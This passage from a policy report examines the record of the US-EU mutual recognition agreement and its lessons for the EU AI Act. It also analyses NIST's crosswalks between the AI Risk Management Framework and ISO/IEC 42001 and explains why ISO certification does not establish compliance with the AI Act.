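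The annex lapsed in 2006, after the EU added limits on emissions and noise to its directive on boats. It covered only safety, so it no longer matched what the EU required. Under the framework text, the two sides had to discuss bringing new assessment procedures into the agreement, but they did not have to add them. An annex of this type refers to a particular set of rules, so it can become useless when one side changes them, even for good reasons.

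### Electrical safety

The electrical safety annex broke down over who should check the European laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment in American workplaces. In the EU, manufacturers could declare similar low-voltage equipment safe themselves. American exporters already had easy access to Europe, so the annex mattered mainly to European exporters.

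Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European authorities to review European laboratories on site. The EU forwarded applications from 15 member states, most of them in languages other than English, and OSHA was unhappy with how little the EU had reviewed them. It insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, began asking for a fee in October 2000, and rejected some applications because they were incomplete or not in English. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a properly working committee could have sorted out such problems. They also report that the American electrical industry opposed the annex because OSHA's requirement gave it some protection from foreign competitors.

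In January 2003 the EU suspended its obligations under the annex. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, the Council of the European Union complained that the United States had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising European bodies and that OSHA had not relied on the European reviews. (Correia de Brito and colleagues mistakenly write that neither side ever suspended the annex.) The suspension changed very little for manufacturers. When someone at an instrument maker asked on a mailing list for product-safety engineers whether to worry, an engineer named Kervill replied, in *MRA US-EU*, that companies simply went back to what they had to do before the agreement.

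In 2007 and 2008 the European Commission went further and proposed that OSHA accept manufacturers' own declarations for electrical products, as the EU did. OSHA refused and, unusually, published its reasons at length in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). By law, OSHA can change a safety rule only on substantial evidence that workers will still have a high degree of protection, and it found no such evidence for self-declaration. In the American system, an independent laboratory tests a prototype before sale and then typically inspects the factory two to four times a year, whereas self-declaration relies on public inspectors to find bad products already on the market. OSHA estimated that adequate market inspections would cost about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its laboratory programme.

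One comment to OSHA quoted a report by market surveillance authorities around the Baltic Sea. They had found failures of varying seriousness in about two thirds of the products they examined, and failures that posed a serious danger in 5–10%. OSHA called these figures anecdotal because the report gave no source data. Inspectors may also look first at products they suspect, in which case the figures would overstate the failure rate of ordinary products. OSHA added that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe's own purposes.

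Even so, OSHA lets the laboratories it has approved use test reports from foreign certification bodies under an international scheme, which saves some repeated testing. It does not directly recognise those bodies' certificates, and the approved laboratory remains responsible for the final decision.

### Medical devices

The medical device annex would have let European bodies inspect manufacturers' quality systems for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and evaluate some low- and medium-risk devices against American requirements. American bodies would have done similar work against EU requirements.

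The FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report prepared with NIST and the European Commission, shows how slowly confidence building went. When the three-year transition was due to end in December 2001, neither side was ready to list a single body, and the joint committee had just extended the transition by two years. In the following twelve months, the FDA carried out six joint audits of European manufacturers with auditors from European bodies. One of these bodies, SGS Yarsley, also carried out two inspections on its own. The FDA confirmed that SGS Yarsley and the German body TÜV Product Service met its criteria. One auditor and two officials from the EU attended courses that the FDA sponsored in London on its quality system requirements.

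Work in the other direction was no further along. In September 2002 officials met in Brussels to discuss what the EU expected of American bodies. In November the FDA was still asking those bodies for more information about their staff, management and legal status.

The annex was defunct by 2003. The progress report mentions no European body that failed the FDA's checks, so a lack of competent bodies is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Approving each body took a great deal of work, and the two sides disagreed about how much control devices needed. The EU let manufacturers of lower-risk devices declare conformity themselves, whereas the FDA wanted to keep its own approach and control even for those devices. The Commission later treated the annex as superseded by other cooperation between the regulators, who went on to share some audits of device makers.

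### Drug-manufacturing inspections under the 1998 terms

The sixth annex covered inspections of drug factories. Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for making medicines consistently and without contamination. The agreement never covered the approval of the medicines themselves. Each side was to rely on the other's inspection reports once it had found the other's regulatory system equivalent to its own.

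The negotiators had not agreed on a definition of GMP, so they printed both sides' definitions in the annex and promised to revisit the matter. The FDA wanted to study each member state's laws, structures and practices as well as the EU directives, and it required European officials to join in training and inspections. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite press reports that American experts suspected the Commission of stalling because it feared that national inspectorates would prove inconsistent with one another. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance, and the agency complained that it had received too little money for the extra work. Canada evaluated the same 15 countries in a shorter transition period, so the task was feasible for a regulator that gave it priority.

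### What the agreement did for trade

According to a draft of American press guidance, which Kervill also posted to the engineers' mailing list, the agreement would cover more than $50 billion in two-way trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues calculate from 1995 figures that the annexes that worked covered only about a fifth of the trade in the five sectors other than boats.

They also find that MRAs are easiest to achieve where they are least needed. In lightly regulated sectors, regulators are willing to trust foreign assessors, but they could often let manufacturers declare compliance themselves. In heavily regulated sectors such as medicines, where market access costs far more, regulators tend to insist on their own checks. Large exporters can also do without an MRA by staying with an assessment body that knows their products and letting it subcontract work abroad. The main beneficiaries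 are therefore new and occasional exporters, which are often smaller companies.

Vancauteren reviewed the economic studies of MRAs for the OECD in 2009. Of nine qualitative studies, six reported a clearly positive effect and three a minor effect or none. Two of three econometric studies also found a positive effect. The third found no effect from the EU's agreement with Australia, but it covered only the first two or three years and sectors with little trade. The effect of an MRA is difficult to separate from that of other changes, and hardly anyone has measured how much companies spend on repeated testing or how often they use an agreement.

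The likely savings are small compared with the total cost of regulatory barriers. Francois and colleagues estimated in 2013 that non-tariff barriers added an average of 21.5% to the cost of American goods exported to the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European goods exported to the US. Correia de Brito and colleagues reckon that repeated testing and certification account for no more than a few of these percentage points. In telecoms, where the MRA worked well, the estimated costs were still 19.1% and 22.9%. These estimates leave out the time lost waiting for approval, which can be expensive when a new model replaces the old one every year or so.

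Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha found in 2012 that commitments on technical barriers in regional trade agreements raised trade by about 7%. They found that harmonising rules or standards usually had a larger effect than mutual recognition, but that MRAs had the larger effect for testing procedures alone. Chen and Mattoo found that an MRA can reduce exports from countries outside it when it covers only goods that originate in the member countries. Few MRAs have this restriction.

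Governments also bear costs, because officials spend years negotiating an MRA and specialists have to maintain it afterwards. Japan gave these costs as its main reason for using a cheaper method, in which the government picks foreign assessment bodies and accepts their results without asking for the same in return. It had recognised only seven bodies this way.

### What it did to regulation

The agreement did not change the rules, but it may have changed how American agencies worked. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Shaffer, which found that the United States had adopted some international standards that mirrored European ones. The US telecoms regulator had begun to let private bodies certify equipment, the FDA had begun a programme for private testing of most medical devices, and NIST had set up a programme to oversee private laboratories. American companies had pressed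 for such reforms, so the MRA was probably not the only cause. Companies had also hoped for reforms to the FDA's and OSHA's own approval procedures, but these did not follow.

Some people feared that recognition would start a race to the bottom. Nicolaïdis considered this argument in *Balancing benefits and costs* (1997) and found little concrete evidence for it. Regulators may care more about their objectives than about a small loss of competitiveness, and they know that any advantage from relaxing rules would not last because other countries can see and copy the change. The paper covers mutual recognition in general, including mutual recognition of rules. An MRA is even less likely to start such a race because exporters must still meet the importing country's requirements.

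Nicolaïdis took other difficulties more seriously. Regulators differ in how they weigh the risk of approving a harmful drug against the risk of keeping a useful one off the market, and recognition can oblige one regulator to accept another's choice. Citizens also have difficulty holding a foreign authority accountable if a product it approved harms them. These concerns help explain why the FDA resisted, although its critics could answer that the 1998 terms still allowed the agency to take any dangerous product off the market.

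Companies could still in principle shop for a lenient assessor among the listed bodies, but the boat builders stayed with the bodies they knew, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than the choice of terms. The 1998 agreement therefore shows a little convergence in American practice and no documented forum shopping. It did not create a visible gap, because the importing side's rules still applied and regulators refused foreign evidence they did not trust.

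### Marine equipment, where the rules were already shared

The EU and the United States signed a separate agreement on marine equipment in 2004. It was comparatively easy to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The agreement covered about 49 types of equipment. Equipment of these types that a European notified body has certified to EU requirements can be sold in the United States without further testing. The same applies in Europe to equipment that the US Coast Guard has certified to American requirements.

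This is an enhanced mutual recognition agreement, so the manufacturer builds to one set of requirements. The rules had already converged, which made recognition possible.

In the same year, the European Commission concluded from its experience that new MRAs between partners with different rules were not worth pursuing, and that it should concentrate on partners who aligned their rules first. Its agreement with Canada had had problems with medical devices. Its agreement with Japan on electrical goods was formally in operation, but apparently nobody had designated any bodies to use it. The agreements with Australia and New Zealand worked well for modest amounts of trade. The Commission's staff paper, which Correia de Brito and colleagues discuss, also observed that a political agreement cannot guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. The United States' parallel *Agreement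 on Mutual Recognition* with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein is narrower than the one with the EU, with annexes only for telecoms equipment, EMC and recreational craft, the three sectors that came into operation under the EU agreement.

### How drug inspections came back

The Joint Committee that oversees the 1998 agreement revived the drug-manufacturing annex on 1 March 2017, when it adopted an amended version in *Decision No 1/2017*. In June the European Commission confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's. In November the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight member states: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) noted in *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* that the FDA had never before recognised another country's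 inspectorate. The FDA was to assess the remaining member states' inspectorates by July 2019.

Unlike in 1998, the two regulators now knew each other's work. EMA (2026) attributes part of the progress to pilot projects on inspections in the intervening years. The new terms also required less of the FDA. Under the 1998 annex, each side had to find the other's regulatory system equivalent. The *United States – European Union Amended Sectoral Annex* lets each side use its own test, an "equivalence" assessment for the EU and a "capability" assessment for the United States. The FDA could therefore find the Swedish inspectorate capable, for example, without declaring the Swedish and American systems equivalent.

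The regulators also kept control of their own decisions. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, writes that they agreed to rely on each other's factual findings. For example, an FDA official reads a French inspector's report on a factory in Lyon and decides what it means under American law. According to the FDA, either side can still require another inspection or take other action if it sees a problem.

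Perhaps the most important change was that recognition now helped the FDA with its own problem of inspecting foreign drug factories. *Drug Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites FDA figures that more than 40% of finished drugs and 80% of active ingredients on the American market came from abroad. The GAO had recommended more foreign inspections. Relying on European inspections of well-run factories would free FDA inspectors to visit riskier ones elsewhere. In FDAnews' *FDA to Recognize GMP Inspections From Eight EU Countries*, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, gave this as the reason for the partnership. European inspectors had carried out 129 inspections in the United States in 2016, so the EU could expect savings too. In the 1990s, by contrast, the pressure for an agreement had come mainly from trade officials and exporters, and the FDA had seen it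 as extra work.

Recognition grew slowly even then. At first, each side focused on inspections within the other's territory, which did little to reduce duplicated visits to factories in third countries. By November 2020 the FDA was willing to accept inspections outside Europe by 19 of 28 European regulators in place of its own, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The EU was not yet applying the corresponding provision for FDA inspections outside the United States when its national authorities agreed to a pilot programme in 2023, according to EMA (2023).

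If the released inspectors did go to riskier factories, recognition improved safety as well as saving money. Gottlieb's statement describes the plan but not how many inspectors moved. Inspection practices probably converged somewhat through years of joint work, while each side kept its own rules. A factory's location determines who inspects it, so the case does not show forum shopping.

### What the record means for the AI Act

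The AI Act provides for agreements of this kind. Under *Article 39* (European Commission edition, as amended to 27 July 2026), a conformity assessment body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with the body's home country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". *Article 39* has applied since 2 August 2025. *Recital 127*, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, adds that the Commission should explore international instruments for this purpose and pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular.

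The EU does not appear to have concluded or begun negotiating a mutual recognition agreement for AI, though early talks could easily go unnoticed. Even under such an agreement, a system examined by an American body would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements.

Legally, the EU and the United States could quickly add AI to the 1998 framework, which is open to new sectors. Under Article 21, a new annex takes effect 30 days after the two sides exchange letters. The framework's history suggests that the steps after agreeing on an annex would be harder. In 2004, the Commission's staff advised against this sort of agreement unless the partner first aligned its rules with the EU's, but Recital 127 encourages the Commission to seek one. European and American rules on AI differ widely, and AI has no counterpart to the IMO's rules on marine equipment.

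The United States would also have little to offer in return. It has no general requirement for an outside body to assess an AI system before sale, so European bodies would have few American rules to test against. Article 39 requires only "an agreement", not expressly one with equal benefits. But the EU complained about an imbalance in electrical safety, and it might not want to grant American assessors access unless its own also benefited.

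The EU's system for assessing AI is unfinished. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's high-risk duties, citing delays in writing standards and in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment. Until those standards and frameworks are in place, a foreign assessment body cannot easily show that it is as good as a European one. The FDA and its European counterparts needed more than three years to approve a handful of device assessors, even though both sides started with established rules.

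Negotiators could avoid some of the old disputes by settling practical matters in advance. The words "equivalent level of compliance" could lead to the same dispute that ended the electrical safety annex, over whether the importing side could check foreign bodies itself. An AI agreement would have to specify who visits the assessors, who pays for the visits, and what language the assessors submit their documents in. Negotiators would also need a way to update it when the rules change, since the boat annex failed after one revision and the EU had already amended the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties applied.

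Demand for such an agreement may be modest, since providers that need a notified body can hire one in Europe. An American assessor that wants this business could set up in the EU, as OSHA says American certifiers must already do for other products that need outside certification. The credit-scoring company would benefit from an American assessor only if the Act required an outside assessment of its system or the company wanted one anyway.

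Drug inspections and OSHA's use of foreign test reports suggest a smaller first step. A European notified body could accept an American laboratory's measurements of an AI system, such as its error rate, but decide for itself whether the system complies with the AI Act. Regulators have found it easier to share evidence than to accept each other's conclusions. But sharing evidence works only if both sides trust the measurements, which is harder while experts disagree about how to measure AI risk.

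Article 39 creates no gap, forum shopping or convergence as long as the EU has no agreement to which it applies. An agreement would give companies more assessors to choose from and so more opportunity for forum shopping, although every assessor would have to apply the same Act.

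## NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

A crosswalk is the easiest way to link two frameworks, and probably the first that a compliance department comes across. A few people can write one by comparing the two documents, and nobody has to accept the result, whereas governments can take years to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement. The crosswalk from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001 is detailed enough to check row by row, and some rows are more accurate than others.

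### Who made the table, and from which texts

NIST lists Microsoft as the provider of the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2023, NIST and INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, held a two-hour online workshop on it. According to the agenda, speakers were to work through examples from the Govern, Map and Measure functions (INCITS/NIST, 2023).

NIST hosts the table. Its left column contains the 72 subcategories of version 1.0 of the framework, which are short statements of what an organisation should achieve under the four functions. The right column lists passages of the ISO standard. Some are clauses from its main body, such as 7.2 on competence. Others come from Annex B, which gives guidance on the 38 controls in Annex A and uses the same numbers, so B.4.2 is the guidance for control A.4.2.

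The table uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO did not publish the standard until December 2023. Standards normally change little in substance after the final draft, but NIST's list gives no date for the table and shows no later version, so readers have to check for themselves whether each match still holds. The revision of the NIST framework could cause more trouble, since it may reword, merge or drop some of the 72 subcategories.

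NIST checks only the column on its own framework for accuracy and leaves the ISO column to the crosswalk's provider. The ISO column labels B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another. It labels B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in some rows and "Management review inputs" in one. GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different matches. These are small slips, but readers have to buy the ISO standard to check that column.

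### What a match asserts

A row in a plain crosswalk shows only that two items are related, according to *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide for NIST's cybersecurity and privacy publications. The items could be equivalent, one could be a prerequisite for the other, or they could merely overlap. The crosswalk saves people a little time by pointing them to relevant passages, which they still have to read.

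The guide describes two more informative styles. In a supportive mapping, each row states whether one item helps to achieve the other, and may add how:

- as one example of how to achieve it, which other methods could replace;
- as an integral part of it;
- as something that has to come first.

The other style uses terms from set theory. One item can be a subset or superset of the other, equal to it, or partly overlapping with it. The mapper must also state whether they are comparing the items' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out, which can change the answer. For example, two NIST frameworks have nearly identical sentences on managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

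Scarfone and colleagues also tell mappers to record who the mapping is for, why they would use it, what kinds of items it compares, which direction it runs and how complete it is. Mappers should give a reason for every relationship and have other experts review a sample, because one person's assumptions can easily affect the mapping. The ISO/IEC 42001 table gives no relationship types or reasons, so its users have to guess what each match means. The table was not required to follow the guide, which came out later and does not cover AI frameworks.

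### Inventories and decommissioning

GOVERN 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that reflect the organisation's risk priorities. The table matches it to five items of ISO guidance, B.4.2 to B.4.6, on documenting resources (data, tools, computing systems and people). An inventory lists a company's AI systems, whereas resource documentation records what goes into them. The two may have been matched because both mention resources.

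Suppose the credit-scoring company has followed those five items and done nothing else. It can name the training data, software, servers and staff behind its credit model, but it may still have no list that includes the chatbot its sales team bought last year or an old scoring model that one bank still uses. If so, nobody will assess the risks of those systems.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate probably has some list of its AI systems, because clause 4.3 requires it to decide what its management system covers. But the company may define that scope narrowly, and the crosswalk does not match GOVERN 1.6 to clause 4.3.

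The match for GOVERN 1.7 is weaker. This subcategory covers procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. Its only match is B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. The table uses B.6.2.6 as something of a catch-all, matching it to 15 of the 72 subcategories.

With that evidence alone, the company would have monitored the model's error rate and might have noticed when to withdraw it, but it might not have planned the withdrawal. Somebody would still have to warn the banks, decide what they would use the next morning, and keep the records a rejected applicant might need for a complaint. In the terms of Scarfone and colleagues, monitoring may come before safe decommissioning, but it is a poor substitute. If a bank's contract required GOVERN 1.7, accepting monitoring records as proof would leave a gap.

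The number of matches is a poor guide to their quality. GOVERN 2.2, on training staff, has only one match, the ISO clause on competence, but it fits well. MEASURE 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, has seven matches, including one on roles and one on aligning the company's policies. They omit the ISO guidance on verification and validation, where one would expect to find security tests.

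A certified organisation may have left out some of the Annex A controls, so a customer has to check its Statement of Applicability before relying on any row that refers to Annex B.

### Less detailed crosswalks

NIST's other crosswalks to ISO standards are coarser. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO's general standard on risk management. The table that NIST hosts for it has four rows, one for each function. The Govern row lists ten clauses and sub-clauses without showing which, if any, concern inventories or decommissioning. According to a note, only the ISO clause on communication and consultation has no match. This is surprising, since several parts of the NIST framework call for consulting outsiders.

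The first version, NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894 Information technology* (2023), was a draft for comment based on a final draft of the standard. A revised version followed in August 2025.

ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments for AI systems. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* also relies on a draft of the ISO text. Its table has 19 rows, one for each category, the level between functions and subcategories. Eight rows are blank, including all four under Manage. This makes sense because an impact assessment describes how a system could affect people but does not itself reduce the harm. A company that has done an assessment can see from the blanks that it still has to decide what to do about the results.

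The ISO/IEC 42001 table has no blanks. The standard is much broader, so the table should have more matches, but the decommissioning row suggests that the mappers also accepted some loose ones, and a blank there would have been more useful.

Some crosswalks take forms other than a table of requirements. For ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339, which cover the life cycle and applications of AI, NIST hosts an essay that describes what the documents have in common and where the framework's advice could add to the standards. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a crosswalk of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts five months later. Starting with terminology is sensible because two organisations that use "risk" differently can agree on a match without meaning the same thing.

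### The crosswalk with Singapore

AI Verify is a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), meant to help companies show through standardised tests how their AI systems behave. NIST and IMDA published a joint crosswalk in October 2023 under an economic partnership between Singapore and the United States. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) said in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that this was the first joint mapping either government had completed with another government.

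The crosswalk pairs NIST's broad categories with much narrower numbered criteria. In NIST (2023), the category GOVERN 1 corresponds to 17 entries under nine headings, including reproducibility, security, fairness and data governance. GOVERN 1 contains seven subcategories, such as those on inventories and decommissioning, so readers have to work out which entries belong to which subcategory. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), links AI Verify to the framework's profile for generative AI.

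Singapore's AI Verify Foundation wrote that companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks, and that the crosswalk was a step towards lowering the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the other's criteria. Both go further than NIST, which warns in its list against assuming full coverage.

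A crosswalk that two governments write together has more authority than one a company submits. It shows that officials on both sides have compared the texts and agreed on an interpretation. But it is still the lowest level of recognition, because neither government committed to accepting the other's evidence.

### Why coverage percentages differ

People who sell or study crosswalks often summarize them with a single figure, such as "80% coverage". That figure depends on which framework is measured against the other and on what counts as a match.

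Suppose a short, invented framework has four requirements: list your AI systems, manage the quality of your data, test your systems, and retire them safely. A longer invented framework has ten: six on data, three on testing and one on complaints. The only matches are between the short framework's data requirement and all six data requirements in the long one, and between its testing requirement and all three on testing.

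Suppose a company that does only what the short framework asks would fully meet two of the long framework's six data requirements and one of its three testing requirements. Suppose also that a company following the long framework would fully meet both of the matched requirements in the short one.

| What counts as covered | Long framework, for a company that follows the short one | Short framework, for a company that follows the long one |
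|---|---|---|
| Any match | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Only requirements fully met | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

All four figures describe the same two texts. Combining the six data requirements into one would also leave the long framework with five requirements and change its 90% to 80%. Every requirement counts equally here, so a company that fails to retire its systems safely loses no more credit than one that forgets to write a list.

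In the NIST-hosted table, all 72 subcategories and all 38 items of Annex B guidance appear at least once. Under the looser rule, each document therefore covers the other completely, including on safe decommissioning, which is a good reason to distrust the rule.

*AspisAI* (2026), which presents a scheme that lets software check compliance with several standards, uses a similar rule. It counts a requirement as covered if it appears in at least one group of matches, and reports coverage of 88.5% (23 of 26 selected requirements). The other three had no natural counterpart.

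Commercial tools count the overlap differently. TheArtOfService's *AI governance* reports that ISO/IEC 42001 covers 34 of the NIST framework's 72 requirements, and that the NIST framework covers 30 of ISO/IEC 42001's 38. On a page about two other documents, TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping* counts 12 mapped controls out of 43 in one place and 9 in another. These figures illustrate how easily the counts change, but they are not evidence of how much the frameworks overlap.

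### The case for crosswalks and unified control lists

One argument for crosswalks is that they save work. Dhiman writes that security staff often pursue ISO certification while engineers follow the NIST framework and lawyers read the AI Act, each working separately. Each group then keeps its own inventory, list of risks and monitoring reports. With a crosswalk, the credit-scoring company can write one description of its model, run one set of bias and performance tests, keep one log of decisions, and cite them wherever a framework requires such evidence.

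This can make systems safer as well as cheaper. Staff who no longer copy the same facts into three documents have more time for testing. After an incident, one record is easier to trust than three that may contradict each other. Crosswalks also give lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary, and they can expose faults in the frameworks. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to report any ambiguous or duplicated requirements so that framework developers can fix them in the next version.

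A unified control list links a single set of controls to every framework, instead of matching two frameworks directly. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) reduces 154 requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework to 12 controls for AI in transport. It merges two requirements only if both demand the same action on the same thing. For example, it keeps data quality checks separate from bias checks, although both involve the dataset.

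When one requirement was stricter, the combined control adopted it. The AI Act specifies what technical documentation must contain, while the other two texts are vaguer, so a company that documents everything on the Act's list should satisfy all three. When neither requirement was stricter overall, as with human oversight, the control combined them. This approach guards against companies settling for the easiest requirement, although a company with no European customers might do more than it has to.

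Butt and colleagues estimate that a company dealing with the three frameworks separately would need 37 documents, compared with 20 under the combined scheme, a reduction of about 46%. Across four deployment scenarios, the reduction ranged from 25% to 50%. They invented the scenarios and judged for themselves which documents a company would need, so the figures are estimates of possible reductions rather than measurements from real companies.

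Butt and colleagues excluded ten of the 72 NIST subcategories as preparatory, and report that their 12 controls cover 55 of the other 62, or 88.7%. Counting the ten as uncovered lowers the figure to 76%. When they regrouped the requirements into eight controls, none of their structural measures favoured either version. They preferred 12 because it separates tasks that different people do at different times.

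### What crosswalks flatten

Dhiman, who also proposes a unified scheme, objects that tables of matching controls make the frameworks look interchangeable. Better wording cannot remove their differences in legal status, subject and idea of risk.

A crosswalk row that links two voluntary documents looks the same as one that links a voluntary document to the AI Act, although only breaching the Act can lead to a fine. Nor can a crosswalk be used to determine whether an ISO certificate has any legal effect in the EU.

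The difference in subject affects the evidence a company holds. Under MEASURE 2.11 in the NIST framework, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The ISO/IEC 42001 table matches MEASURE 2.11 to guidance on assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society. The credit-scoring company could write a thoughtful assessment of who might suffer from unfair refusals without measuring refusal rates for different groups of applicants.

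Under MAP 1.5, an organisation determines how much risk it will tolerate. The crosswalk matches this to a general ISO clause on risk planning. Under both, the organisation sets the level itself, whereas the AI Act has a fixed list of high-risk uses.

Defenders of crosswalks can reply that these are misreadings, since a plain match doesn't mean that two items are equivalent. Labeling each match with a relationship type would prevent some of them. The Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)*, which links a unified control list to NIST's profile for generative AI, gives each match a relationship type and a numerical score. But its opening rows all have the type "intersects with" and a score of 5, so readers still have to compare the texts to see what overlaps.

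The objection seems right about how people use crosswalks, but it is weaker against using them as an index. The credit-scoring company can safely use the table to find documents it already has. It then needs to read the requirement itself and check whether those documents meet it.

### Whether separate mappers would agree

A crosswalk is more trustworthy if people working separately would make the same matches. No published study appears to have tested this for AI risk frameworks. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this agreement, but they plan to have two independent practitioners classify 30 requirements and would revise their method if agreement were poor.

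Their software found no broken links in their own catalogue, but such a check cannot detect a wrong reference. The catalogue cites ISO controls numbered A.12 to A.18, including for human oversight, but the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 stop at A.10. An outside reviewer with a copy of the standard would have noticed that the cited controls don't exist.

The nearest test comes from the life sciences. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people judged whether the rules in each of 101 pairs agreed or diverged, or whether one was silent on the matter. They gave the same answer for about 90% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. It was 0.98 for silence but only around 0.8 for agreement and divergence. Neither person had a formal qualification in regulatory affairs, and they deliberately worked from different instructions.

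This is encouraging, but the two people were given pairs that had already been picked out. Someone matching the NIST framework to the ISO guidance first has to find the pairs among 2,736 possible combinations (72 × 38).

Even careful readers can differ somewhat over what a framework's requirements are, before they begin to match them to another's. In *Mining and Classifying Privacy and Data Protection Requirements in Issue Reports* (2021), three researchers separately identified the requirements in the EU's data protection regulation and in an ISO privacy framework. Each found between 95 and 100 in the regulation and 36 or 37 in the ISO framework, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 and 0.72 respectively.

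Shared crosswalks would make such disagreements easier to find and correct. NIST already runs a programme for cybersecurity and privacy in which experts submit mappings in a standard format, so people and software can compare them in one place, but its AI crosswalks are separate documents in different formats. A shared collection for AI could show the version of each text, the reason for each match and any objections to it. Somebody would have to maintain it, and Butt and colleagues say they have not measured how much work even one revision of a standard would cause.

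NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 shows where a gap could arise between the two documents, most clearly on decommissioning, but there is no documented case of anyone accepting the wrong evidence because of such a gap. The crosswalk lists similarities between the documents but doesn't show that their requirements are converging or provide evidence of forum shopping.

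## Why ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Compliance with a standard creates this presumption only if the European Commission has requested the standard, reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. For quality management, the Commission asked for a new European standard instead of using ISO's. A certified company has still paid an outside auditor to examine how it manages AI, which is more outside scrutiny than the Act will require of most companies that sell stand-alone high-risk systems.

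### From the Commission's request to the presumption

Article 40 of the AI Act provides for the presumption of conformity. The process starts when the European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies from 34 European countries. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025 to match the adopted text. The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) lists ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

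A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. National bodies comment on each draft in a stage called the enquiry and then normally hold a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal only after this check, and the citation gives the standard legal effect.

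The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority doubts that a company's software for ranking job applicants keeps adequate logs. If the company followed a cited standard on logging, the authority has to show that the logs fall short of the Act. Otherwise, the company has to show that the logs comply, which it may do in any way that works because harmonised standards are voluntary.

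The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a harmonised standard covers. Each harmonised standard must contain a table, Annex Z, that links its clauses to the Act's requirements and states which relevant requirements it covers only partly or not at all. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be counted as covering the requirements dealt with there. Annex Z resembles NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, but the crosswalk did not have to list what was missing, and no authority had to approve it before companies used it.

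### Why the Commission did not use ISO's standard

European standards bodies often adopt international standards unchanged, and an agreement between CEN and ISO makes this easy. The European Files reports that JTC 21 can adopt ISO and IEC standards on AI where they are relevant, to keep differences small. The European Commission also says it prefers international standards, but in its 2025 request it told CEN and CENELEC not to base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC text unless they could ensure that it was compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations.

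The main difficulty is that the standard and the AI Act protect different interests. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. The Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. ISO's general risk management standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

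Suppose the recruitment software gives low scores to capable applicants over the age of 50. The risk to the company's objectives is that customers leave or someone sues. That risk may be small if the applicants never learn why they were rejected, but the harm to them is just as large.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess a system's impact on people, so a conscientious certified company should notice if the system could harm them. But the company sets its own criteria for how much risk to accept. Although the AI Act also leaves the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Article 9 requires the provider to consider harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. An authority can later reject the provider's judgement.

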